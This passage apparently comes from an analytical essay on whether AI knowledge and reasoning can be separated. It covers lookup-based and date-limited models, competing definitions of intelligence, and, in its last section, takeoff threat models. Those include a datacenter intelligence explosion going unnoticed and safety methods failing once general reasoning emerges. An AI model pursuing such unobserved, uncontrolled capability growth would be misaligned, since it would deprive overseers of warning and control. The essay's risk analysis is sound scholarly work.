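If facts and reasoning occupied different layers, removing one without the other would be much easier. Yang and colleagues concluded that knowledge lies mainly in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. But Merullo and colleagues damaged factual recall by editing later layers. More recently, *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' internal activity across 24 benchmarks and found no statistically significant difference between factual and reasoning tasks in how sparse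 the activity was in the lowest layers. Adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every question also changed the order of the benchmarks considerably.

Wang and colleagues did find a difference in when the answer could be read from a model's internal state. They trained a simple classifier to predict the correct multiple-choice option from the model's state at a point before it had written anything. In three models, the classifier worked well on two factual benchmarks. On two reasoning benchmarks, it did little better than always guessing the most common option, except in one model, where it did moderately better. This is what we would expect if models often retrieve a fact at once but have to construct the answer to a reasoning problem. Wang and colleagues point out that these are associations, since they didn't alter the models to see what would happen.

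### Training on less text

Developers could also put fewer facts into a model from the start. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with a billion parameters on 40 billion unique tokens, repeating some of them. Training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. The network passes its internal state repeatedly through a fast-updating module and a slow-updating one, so it does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary network of its size. It learned only from pairs of instructions and responses, and training adjusted it only for errors in the responses.

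The table compares HRM-Text with models trained on far more text. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH contains harder contest problems, and MMLU tests broad knowledge.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens read | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text | 1 billion | 0.06 trillion | 84.5 | 56.2 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 9 trillion | 77.7 | 48.0 | 58.0 |
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5 | 40.0 | 65.8 |
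| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 36 trillion | 53.0 | 34.2 | 64.5 |

HRM-Text did best at mathematics and was competitive on broad knowledge. The results show that a model can learn to solve such problems without reading trillions of tokens, but not that it can do so without facts, because the training material included rewritten Wikipedia articles. It also included large collections of mathematics problems with solutions, so HRM-Text was trained extensively on the kind of task in the table.

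The model's unusual design was not the main reason it did well in mathematics. An ordinary transformer with a billion parameters, trained in the same way at the same cost, scored 75.1 on GSM8K and 48.4 on MATH, which beat Qwen3.5 and was about level with Olmo 3 or better. Switching to the new design also raised the MMLU score from 53.2 to 60.7 without new sources of facts. MMLU evidently measures more than stored knowledge, so comparing mathematics and MMLU scores is only a rough way to separate reasoning from facts. A cleaner experiment would give several models the same training in reasoning and vary only the number of facts in their training text.

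### Models that look facts up

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, came closer to building what Karpathy described. They extracted 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, each made up of an entity, a relation and a value (such as Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio). They put the facts in a database and inserted lookup commands into the text. During training, they didn't penalize the model for failing to predict the values, so training didn't reward memorizing them. The model learned to write the lookup command and use the value the database returned.

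A model of this kind with 382 million parameters wrote short biographies in which 31.9 percent of the claims were correct, compared with 14.0 percent for an otherwise identical model without lookups and 34.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The models with lookups did about as well as those without on tests of general language understanding. Facts in a database are also easy to correct or delete, whereas the edit by Merullo and colleagues removed facts indiscriminately.

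These are impressive gains for a small model, but about two-thirds of its claims were still unsupported. It also relied on models that knew far more to identify which facts were worth looking up. GPT-4o, a much larger model, marked these facts in 1,000 documents, and Zhao and colleagues used those examples to train an 8-billion-parameter model to mark them in the remaining documents. *Co-LMLM* (2026) develops the method further by letting the model learn when and how to search, though its developers still decide in advance which stretches of text count as facts.

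Giving a model whole articles doesn't solve the problem either. When Zhao and colleagues gave a small ordinary model the four most relevant Wikipedia articles, it became much better at filling in missing facts and beat the version with the database, but it did worse at writing biographies. They noted that irrelevant material can distract small models.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Researchers have also built models that lack information about events after a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion parameters, trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. Talkie, described in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens published before 1930. Its makers used conventional software to read the scanned pages because modern AI tools sometimes insert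 present-day facts into old text. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 doesn't reliably remove its information about later events.

Such models could help test the general-algorithm view. Someone could give a model whose training text ends in 1913 the physics of its day and see whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would show that the model could produce a major theory that was not in its training text. Failure would show much less, because the model's 54 billion tokens of training text are few by modern standards.

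The published tests mostly don't separate facts from reasoning. Luo and colleagues tested their model on 2,344 historical events to find out how much it knew and whether its knowledge stopped at its cutoff date. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. Talkie, which learned only from its period's own writing, was best at judging which answers were likely in that period. But when models had to write out answers to knowledge questions, Talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 and the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Kimi K3 is far more capable overall, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing decades. It does show that training a model only on a period's writing doesn't make it the best source of facts about that period.

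### Knowing what to look up

Suppose a patient has a fever two weeks after returning from Ghana. A doctor who thinks of malaria can look up the right test and drug. A doctor who has never heard of malaria might still find it by searching for "fever after travel", but she would have to recognize that the trip was relevant and judge which results fit the patient.

Picking one entry from a database of 54.6 million takes about 26 bits of information if all are equally likely, whereas the year stored in that entry may contain only 9. If a question asks when Napoleon was born, the question provides nearly all of the 26 bits. If it describes a puzzling illness, many of them have to come from information already stored in the model. So a database saves the most space in the model when the question names the fact needed to answer it.

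When David Rein and colleagues introduced the GPQA test in 2023, they gave its questions to skilled people from other fields, who could search the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. These non-experts got 34 percent right, when guessing would have given them 25 percent. Experts in the relevant field got 65 percent. The non-experts were intelligent and could look up facts, but they lacked the background to find the right ones and put them together.

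Small models are also poor at acting on their own ignorance, whereas Karpathy's core is supposed to recognize when it lacks knowledge. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that small reasoning models often express uncertainty but rarely make progress as a result. Further reflection helped them carry out solutions that were already within reach, but did little when they lacked a fact. The study therefore trains a small model to query an outside model at such points. *Evolve* (2026) describes a system that sends every factual question to an external store instead of letting the small model decide when to do so, on the grounds that small models are unreliable judges of what they know.

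In a 2024 post that the blogger Simon Willison quoted, Karpathy wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. A model learns to weigh evidence, for example, by reading arguments about particular crimes, diseases and bridges. Karpathy's solution is to have large models rewrite the data in a form better suited to teaching a small one. VibeThinker learned in roughly this way, from the worked solutions of stronger models. If a good core can only be made this way, someone still has to train a large, fact-filled model first. The core would need less computing power to run, but it would not show that reasoning can develop without much knowledge.

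Looking facts up also takes time, and it can cause a model to miss connections between them. Among 1,000 facts there are almost 500,000 pairs. A model that has stored the facts may connect two that fit together, while a model that keeps them in a database can do so only if it searches for both. Karpathy accepts part of this point. He told Patel that a core should keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that looks up everything can't think in its head.

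The separation therefore works best for obscure facts that a question clearly points to, and for problems that need few facts, such as those in contest mathematics. It works less well for the concepts that a model uses to understand a problem, and nobody has established how many of those a broadly capable core would need. One way to find out would be to give VibeThinker a good search engine and measure how much of its 17-point deficit to Kimi K2.5 on GPQA-Diamond disappears.

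## How definitions of intelligence treat built-in information

Karpathy's cognitive core would reason well but contain few facts. Whether that would make it highly intelligent depends on the definition, because definitions differ in how much an agent's existing information counts toward its intelligence. People who make claims about general intelligence often don't specify which definition they mean. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test.

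### Competence and intelligence

An agent's competence is what it can achieve now with everything it has, including stored facts. Many researchers use "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean the ability to gain new competence.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate the difference between intelligence and success with a game. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" You keep the note if you answer yes and lose it if you answer no. After a few rounds, any sensible player always says yes. But the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that yes is the more intelligent answer in that round, although no is the more successful one. Someone who had watched the man play before would also say no, and would be more competent at the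 game without being any better at reasoning.

Among people, competence is fairly good evidence of intelligence. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been able to learn it. But a chess program may play well only because its programmers were intelligent.

The definitions are easier to compare using two imaginary agents, an expert and a learner. The expert has a detailed and accurate model of our world, from the laws of physics to bus timetables, but can't learn anything new. The learner starts with no knowledge of any particular world but learns from data almost as efficiently as possible.

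### Averaging over every computable world

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is a sum over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

An environment is any program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simpler environments count for more, as in the universal prior.

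The agent faces each environment separately, without being told which one it is in. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent can move up or down and earns a reward whenever it changes direction. The reward halves every round, so an agent that takes ten rounds to notice the pattern misses more than 99 percent of what it could have earned. An agent with a built-in habit of alternating would do very well here but very badly in the equally simple environment that rewards moving the same way each time. To do well in both, an agent has to work out quickly which one it is in.

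The expert scores badly by this measure because even perfect performance in our world adds almost nothing to the total. If our world contains a million bits of brute facts, its weight is at most about 2^(−1,000,000), a decimal point followed by some 300,000 zeros. The learner scores well because it succeeds in most of the simple environments, which account for nearly all of the weight.

Legg and Hutter expect IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score very low for the same reason. They rank it below a simple program that records which actions have worked well, usually repeats the best one, and tries a random action 10 percent of the time.

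### AIXI, and who would beat it here

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described before the measure existed. AIXI combines Solomonoff's predictor with planning:

1. It weights every computable environment in light of its observations and rewards so far, as Solomonoff's predictor does with its hypotheses.
2. It considers every possible course of future actions and responses, and calculates the total reward it can expect from each plan.
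3. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process.

AIXI gets the top score because the measure weights environments exactly as AIXI does. Like Solomonoff's predictor, it is uncomputable.

The agent with the highest average score over all worlds may not have the highest score in this one. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has remarked that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth would outperform AIXI here. If AIXI had started at Cooper Creek in 1861 with no data, it would have had less information about nardoo, an edible fern, than the explorers Burke and Wills did. It would have learned extremely fast, but it would first have had to learn basic facts such as its need for food.

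In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that a computable agent can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's top score without learning, by storing AIXI's early moves in a large enough table. Legg and Hutter had already accepted this kind of case. They write that dealing with a hard problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence," but they would still call an agent with an impossibly large table of ready-made answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments. Built-in information can therefore raise an agent's score greatly if it is useful across many simple worlds, which information about Earth is not.

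### A prior that makes the best agent do nothing

All of these scores depend on the choice of reference machine. For prediction, the invariance theorem limits the damage that an unlucky choice of machine can do. Leike and Hutter show that agents that act have no such protection. Their construction works for any computable policy, such as doing nothing:

1. Define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, its rewards drop to zero forever. Leike and Hutter call this "going to hell."
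2. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.01. Build a new prior that gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture of all environments a weight of ε/2.

This is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some weight. But AIXI now initially assigns odds of 100 to 1 that any action will send it to hell. While it does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the odds don't change. Acting gives it at most a 1 in 101 chance of any further reward, so its expected reward from acting is less than 0.01. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing.

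A predictor with a bad prior makes mistakes and learns from them, but this agent never tests whether the harm it expects would occur, so it never sees the evidence against its prior. The reference machine that produces the prior can be simple. With ε = 0.01, a prefix of only 7 bits lets it run any program written for the ordinary machine.

Leike and Hutter use such machines to show that AIXI can score close to zero and that any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum. So the expert also scores close to the maximum on some machine. Legg and Hutter knew that a change of machine could reorder agents but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. The bad machines are clearly unnatural, as Leike and Hutter say. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, and without one the formula can't determine whether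 knowledge of Earth is worth almost nothing or almost everything.

### Counting the cost

In 2008 Yudkowsky proposed defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization." Optimization here means steering the world toward outcomes the agent prefers, and he measures it in bits. If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is as good as the one the agent achieved, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization. For example, an agent exerts 10 bits if it opens a lock with 1,024 possible codes on the first try. "Efficient" means that the amount of optimization is divided by the resources the agent used. "Cross-domain" excludes animals such as beavers, which build dams very well but do little else.

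Built-in information can make an agent look very efficient. The agent with the notebook of codes opens each lock with almost no effort, while an agent that has to search for the code uses much more time and energy. But someone had to fill the notebook, perhaps by making thousands of observations, and counting that work as a resource removes much of the advantage.

Whether the expert is an efficient cross-domain optimizer also depends on what counts as a domain. It is competent in surgery, tax law, sailing and all the other domains in our world, so by that standard it qualifies. It fails only if we include domains its model doesn't cover, and Yudkowsky's interest in how people reached the Moon suggests that he would include them.

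Legg and Hutter reject dividing a system's performance by the resources it uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a fair point about how people use the word "intelligent", but someone choosing between two equally able AI systems would still want to know if one costs a thousand times as much to run.

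### Knowledge as part of the score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count knowledge directly. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their test has ten components, adapted from a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and each is worth 10 points:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
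|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are an outdated guide to what AI can do. But in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, relies on their figures.

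The general knowledge questions include who the president of the United States is and what Iran's Guardian Council does. A newcomer could not answer them by reasoning alone. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems do best in areas that draw on vast training data, naming general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points in those areas and 28 of the other 70.

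The expert might score about 85, losing the 10 points for storing new memories and the 5 on-the-spot reasoning points that require finding rules it hasn't seen before. On its first day, the learner would score close to zero because it wouldn't understand the questions. But knowledge beyond that of a well-educated adult earns no extra points, so knowing every bus timetable wouldn't raise the expert's score.

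Under this definition, looking facts up does not fully substitute for knowing them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe reliance on search tools as a "capability contortion," a workaround that hides a weakness in memory. Karpathy's core stays small by looking facts up instead of storing them, so it would lose points even if it did its job perfectly.

Adding up the components can also hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area makes up for failure in another. If we multiplied the components and took the tenth root instead, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total from 57 to 0. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize the problem and recommend reporting the whole profile of scores. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), their definition specifies precisely whom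 the AI has to match, but not whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Discounting a head start

Chollet takes almost the opposite approach. He argues that developers can "buy" any level of skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so a measure of intelligence has to take both into account. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, the formula is:

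intelligence = average over tasks of [ value of the skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

All three quantities in the fraction refer to the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- **Priors** are the share of that program's information that the system contains at the start. (This differs from the usual meaning of "prior" as a set of probabilities.)
- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during practice, as a proportion of the same program. A slow learner that needs the same lesson several times has it counted each time.
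- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the program that one could not get from the system's starting state and the simplest solution to the practice problems.

For example, suppose the shortest good program for a task contains 1,000 bits of information. A system starts with 50 of them and gets the other 950 from practice, but the simplest solution to the practice problems would use only 350 of those 950. That leaves 600 of the program's 1,000 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 0.6, and the fraction is 0.6 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.6. A second system starts with 950 bits and gets the last 50 from practice. Its generalization difficulty can't be more than 0.05, so the fraction is at most 0.05. Both systems end up with the same skill, but the one with less built-in information scores at least 12 times as high.

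The expert scores zero because it has nothing left to generalize on tasks it has already mastered and never acquires the skill on any others. The learner scores very well. Knowledge unrelated to the task barely affects the score, so a system that contains an encyclopedia loses almost nothing on a puzzle about colored grids.

It is hard to decide which built-in information is a head start and which is part of the ability to learn. Chollet says that testers should control for knowledge about the world, such as the fact that objects don't vanish. But he regards assumptions about how to learn, such as the expectation that the world has a hierarchical structure, as part of intelligence. The formula makes no such exception, because it counts anything in the starting state that helps to specify the solution. Chollet concedes that the boundary is subjective. An agent that expects the codes in a town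 to follow some simple rule seems to have a good learning strategy, while one that expects square numbers seems to know something about the town. An agent that expects simple arithmetic rules is somewhere in between.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, since they depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Chollet therefore recommends comparing systems that start with similar knowledge, using tests such as ARC-AGI that require only the kind of knowledge humans seem to have from birth. In the spring of 2026, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the newest version would be real progress toward AGI. Scores rose rapidly over the following months.

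### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose measuring AI progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, without adjusting for any advantage it starts with. Their goal is a system that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They argue that testing what a system can already do would require an ever-growing list of tests.

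Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition close to Chollet's, but the two definitions can disagree about built-in information. In the town of locks, the agent with the higher prior for the square rule needed three locks to reach even odds, and the other needed ten. By speed of adaptation, the first agent is more than three times as good. Chollet's formula would count that higher prior as built-in information, which would reduce or reverse the agent's advantage. Goldfeder and colleagues expect fast adaptation to require strong assumptions about the world, and they recommend training on large amounts of unlabeled data to acquire generic knowledge.

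The learner beats the expert at new tasks. But an agent that has already mastered a task needs no time to adapt to it, so the expert would get a perfect result on any task in its model. Testers would have to know what each system contains to choose tasks that are new to it. They would also have to decide whether speed means hours, examples or computing power, and which tasks are useful enough to include, a question that Goldfeder and colleagues leave to others.

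### The argument over "general"

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, one of the paper's authors, had argued about generality in public a few months earlier, in a December 2025 exchange described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that people seem general to themselves but are highly specialized. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember and search enough positions.

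Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence." He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)." He also found it amazing that people could invent chess or build a 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

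In their paper, Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they are not confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. Following Legg and Hutter, they define universal intelligence as acting intelligently in all computable environments. They define general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task with enough time and resources. They deny that people have either. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they say, its limited time, memory and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and people can't perceive their own blind spots.

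Hassabis's theoretical point is weak as a definition, because an ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. A laptop could run a program for any computable task if someone supplied one, but it couldn't necessarily find the program itself. His parenthesis about data also leaves out how much data an agent needs, which is the quantity in dispute. An agent that can learn anything with enough data may need anywhere from a few examples to a few million years' worth.

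Counting how many of all possible problems an agent can solve is also a poor test. Nearly all of these problems have no pattern, so no finite agent could learn them, and every agent would rank as about equally narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions that cover every computable task, including Legg and Hutter's. But Legg and Hutter had already argued that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because the measure gives simple environments more weight.

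Hassabis and LeCun agree on most of the facts, including that people learn an unusually wide range of useful things and that built-in biases help them do it. Hassabis emphasizes how far this learning takes people beyond what they evolved to do, while LeCun emphasizes how much they still cannot learn. We cannot infer from either claim how much of a person's competence comes from learning ability and how much from information.

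### Where the ranking reverses

Most of the definitions can favor either agent, depending on how we apply them:

| Definition | Higher score | What would reverse the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Learner | A reference machine on which our world is simple |
| Yudkowsky | Learner, if the domains include unfamiliar worlds | Including only domains that the expert knows |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Expert | Educating the learner before the test |
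| Chollet | Learner | Nothing, as long as the expert can't learn |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Learner | Including many tasks that the expert has mastered |

If we measure competence in our world, whether an expert outranks a learner depends on when we measure it. Suppose that a million facts matter and that 0.1 percent of them change each day, as shops close and officials leave office. The expert starts with all million facts but never updates them. The learner starts with none and learns 5,000 a day. After t days, the expert has 1,000,000 × 0.999ᵗ correct facts, and the learner has 5,000,000 × (1 − 0.999ᵗ), until it knows them all. After about 182 days, each has about 833,000 correct facts. After a year, the expert has about 694,000 and the learner has practically all of them.

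### Choosing a measure

Someone who wants to know what a system can do now should measure its competence, regardless of where that competence comes from. A hospital considering a diagnostic program needs correct diagnoses for its patients, whether the program reasons them out or relies on a million memorized cases. The profile that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend is useful for a broad overview of competence, though the hospital would do better to test the program on its own cases. A low score on Chollet's measure would not make a competent program less useful to the hospital, nor would it make a program that had memorized how to build a weapon less dangerous.

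Measures of learning are more useful when the task will change or nobody can specify it in advance. If a new disease appears, a program that stores a million old cases may be no help, and the hospital will want one that can learn from the first fifty patients. Chollet's measure is better for testing whether researchers have improved the learning process, because a developer can't raise the score just by adding relevant facts. Speed of adaptation is better for choosing a system to use, since a buyer benefits from built-in information as much as from a better learning algorithm. Legg and Hutter's measure is mainly useful for proving things about idealized agents.

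A high score for learning isn't enough to predict how soon a system will be competent in a particular place, because that also depends on how much it can observe. If the learner in the example had access to only 500 facts a day instead of 5,000, it would take about three years instead of six months to catch up with the expert, although its ability to learn would be the same.

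## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

Many forecasts about dangerous AI depend on how long a shortage of observations would hold back a machine that learned far better than people do. If the machine could work out most of what it needed to know by reasoning, people might have only weeks between the first sign of danger and a system they couldn't control. If it first had to collect a lot of information, people would probably have longer and might be able to watch it do so.

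### One method or many

*Foom & Doom 1*, by Steven Byrnes, describes the classic story of a fast takeoff, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Byrnes thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and guesses that the last stretch of research before superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years. The scenario *AI 2027* estimates millions. A reader objected that a simple core can still take a long time to find. One could explain the core of today's language models in about 30 pages, but researchers took many years to develop it.

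*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* separates two hypotheses about such a core. On the compact hypothesis, a single method works well on nearly all the problems that come up in the real world. On the ensemble hypothesis, a general mind consists of many narrow methods, plus something that chooses among them, combines them or makes new ones. ("Compact" here means not built from parts. The essay doesn't count AIXI as compact, although a short formula describes it.)

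Suppose an AI works in 100 fields, and a month of research on a method halves the errors the AI makes when using it. If one method serves every field, a month of research halves the errors in all 100. If each field has its own method, the same result takes 100 months. The essay concludes that takeoff would be considerably faster in the first case. In the second case, a mind far beyond human ability might cost more than anyone would want to pay.

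This argument has two weaknesses. Transfer between fields multiplies the gain from each improvement, but it doesn't stop the gains from shrinking. The first halving removes 50 percent of the original errors, the second 25 percent and the third 12.5 percent, whether in one field or a hundred. The 100 months of work could also be finished in one month because, as one commenter pointed out, an AI can run many copies of itself, and 100 copies could each take a field. Under the ensemble hypothesis, progress takes more work, but it is slow only if something else, such as the supply of data, can't be sped up.

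The essay's evidence comes from the human brain. Damage to a particular region can leave people unable to recognize faces but still able to recognize objects, and in a much rarer condition people can recognize faces but not objects. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human faces, but by nine months they are better with human faces. These findings suggest that people use specialized methods even for tasks this similar. But in people born blind, the region that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille, so the brain also has some general ability to build specialized parts.

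Another commenter therefore proposed a third kind of mind, which needs a special process for each kind of task but can create new ones as it goes. People seem to be at least partly like this. Improving the part that creates the processes would help in every new field. The essay's author replied that this improvement would help a mind learn a new field faster without making it more accurate in the fields it already knew.

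How much time faster thinking saves in learning a job depends on how much of that time goes to waiting for observations. Suppose a job takes 100 days to learn, with 90 days of thinking and 10 of waiting. A mind that thinks ten times as fast will learn it in 19 days. If the job instead takes 10 days of thinking and 90 of waiting, the same mind will need 91 days. A better learner may also need fewer observations, but it will still need some.

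### Whether generality has a threshold

*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that general intelligence is all or nothing. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, the property that lets a computer, in principle, run any program that another computer can. A machine that narrowly lacks this property is qualitatively more limited. Similarly, in Ruthenis's view, a generally intelligent system can form a concept of anything it encounters and immediately use that concept in its plans.

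Ruthenis argues that language models can't do this. A model given "vulpnftj = -1" can compute that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although that name almost certainly wasn't in its training data. Ruthenis suggests that the model has a ready-made slot for variables and fills it in, and that everything else it does is a more elaborate version of the same process. If so, it would have an enormous amount of crystallized intelligence and no fluid intelligence.

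If this is right, people could get very little warning. A system's first general reasoning might have so little influence on its behavior that tests would mostly measure its older, specialized habits. Safety methods that worked on such a system could fail once general reasoning took over. Ruthenis also worries that developers already use far more computing power than a minimal general mind would need. The first generally intelligent system might then far surpass human ability during a single training run.

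A critic who debated Ruthenis agreed that there is a threshold but thought computers and many animals had crossed it long ago. A machine needs only memory and some simple control rules to run any program, and adding general planning methods to such machines has not produced a sudden leap in ability. The critic suggested that other animals may run much the same algorithms as people, but on poorer content. On this view, humans became more capable because language and culture let them gradually accumulate better concepts.

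Ruthenis answered with an example. If someone who has forgotten tic-tac-toe is told the rules and given an hour to think, they can work out that the center square is valuable before playing a single game. An animal, by contrast, learns both what a new fruit is and whether it is good to eat by tasting it. The critic replied that nobody can explain a game to an animal without language, so its failure to learn this way doesn't show that it lacks the algorithm. Tic-tac-toe is also a favorable case for Ruthenis because its rules, like those of chess, describe the game completely.

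The AI results of 2026 make the threshold hard to locate. Models worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and settled open problems in mathematics, which is hard to describe as merely filling in slots. If these models have crossed the threshold, they didn't immediately become superintelligent in every field. If they haven't, much of what the threshold was supposed to explain is possible without crossing it. Ruthenis allows that a system may need time to grow into its intelligence, so a sudden jump could still come later.

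If the critic is right, there is more chance of warning, because people can watch content accumulate. But change could still be fast. Human culture grew slowly partly because every person had to learn it from scratch, whereas a program can copy everything it has learned to another computer.

### A superintelligence built in a datacenter

Much current concern is about AI that does AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that if AI automates this research, each improvement could speed up the next enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ones. Most of this could happen inside a company's datacenters before the rest of the world noticed.

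In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would soon follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep getting higher scores on its tests without becoming able to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company.

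Reed starts from the premise that AI systems become good at what they get to practice. Much recent progress comes from simulated tasks that reward a model for success. Mechanize, a company that builds these tasks, says an engineer spends about a week on each one to fix a single observed failure in a leading model. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* likewise reports that researchers solve the domains they focus on but only sometimes see wider gains.

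Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who must judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a typical job includes many small tasks like this one. Building a separate training program for each would cost more than it saved.

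Later results weaken this premise without refuting it. Models have done well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and at unsolved problems in mathematics, which they had probably not practiced directly. But in both cases a computer can check each attempt, which isn't true of most work.

Reed then argues that for most tasks the data needed for practice doesn't exist. Coding is an exception, because the internet contains a vast amount of working code, which provides direct examples of the task. The internet also contains plenty of advice on negotiating with armed groups, but no detailed record of what each move in thousands of negotiations led to. Training on the advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, because it only increases how much a system learns from each example, and here there are no examples.

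That last step is correct, but the amount of relevant data is rarely zero. A manual, a memoir and a thousand customer complaints each rule out some ways of doing a job badly. Someone who has only read about a trade still has to learn it, but will usually learn it faster than someone who has read nothing about it.

Reed also doubts that sample efficiency has improved much, because most of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats it as a serious possibility. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. For small models, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed to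 reach the same score to a twelfth, while switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design cut it to a little over a quarter.

The experimenters caution that many design improvements help mainly in much larger models. The result also supports Reed less than it seems to, because the better text came mostly from filtering the same copy of the web more cleverly. As the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out, automated researchers could test such filters themselves within the datacenter.

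Simulations might make up for missing data, but Reed doubts that an isolated AI could tell whether its simulations were any good. Even in software, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. An AI trying to make its successor better at winning elections would have a much less reliable test.

Some of the information may not exist yet, an idea Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek. What people will buy depends on preferences they reveal only when they choose. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. A strategy planned alone for weeks proves useless within about five minutes, because the other players do things the planner didn't expect.

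This is a good argument about markets, elections and wars, where success depends on what other people decide. It is weaker in fields where known laws determine most of the result. For example, an engineer can simulate airflow over a wing well enough to reject most bad designs before building anything.

### Learning quickly after leaving

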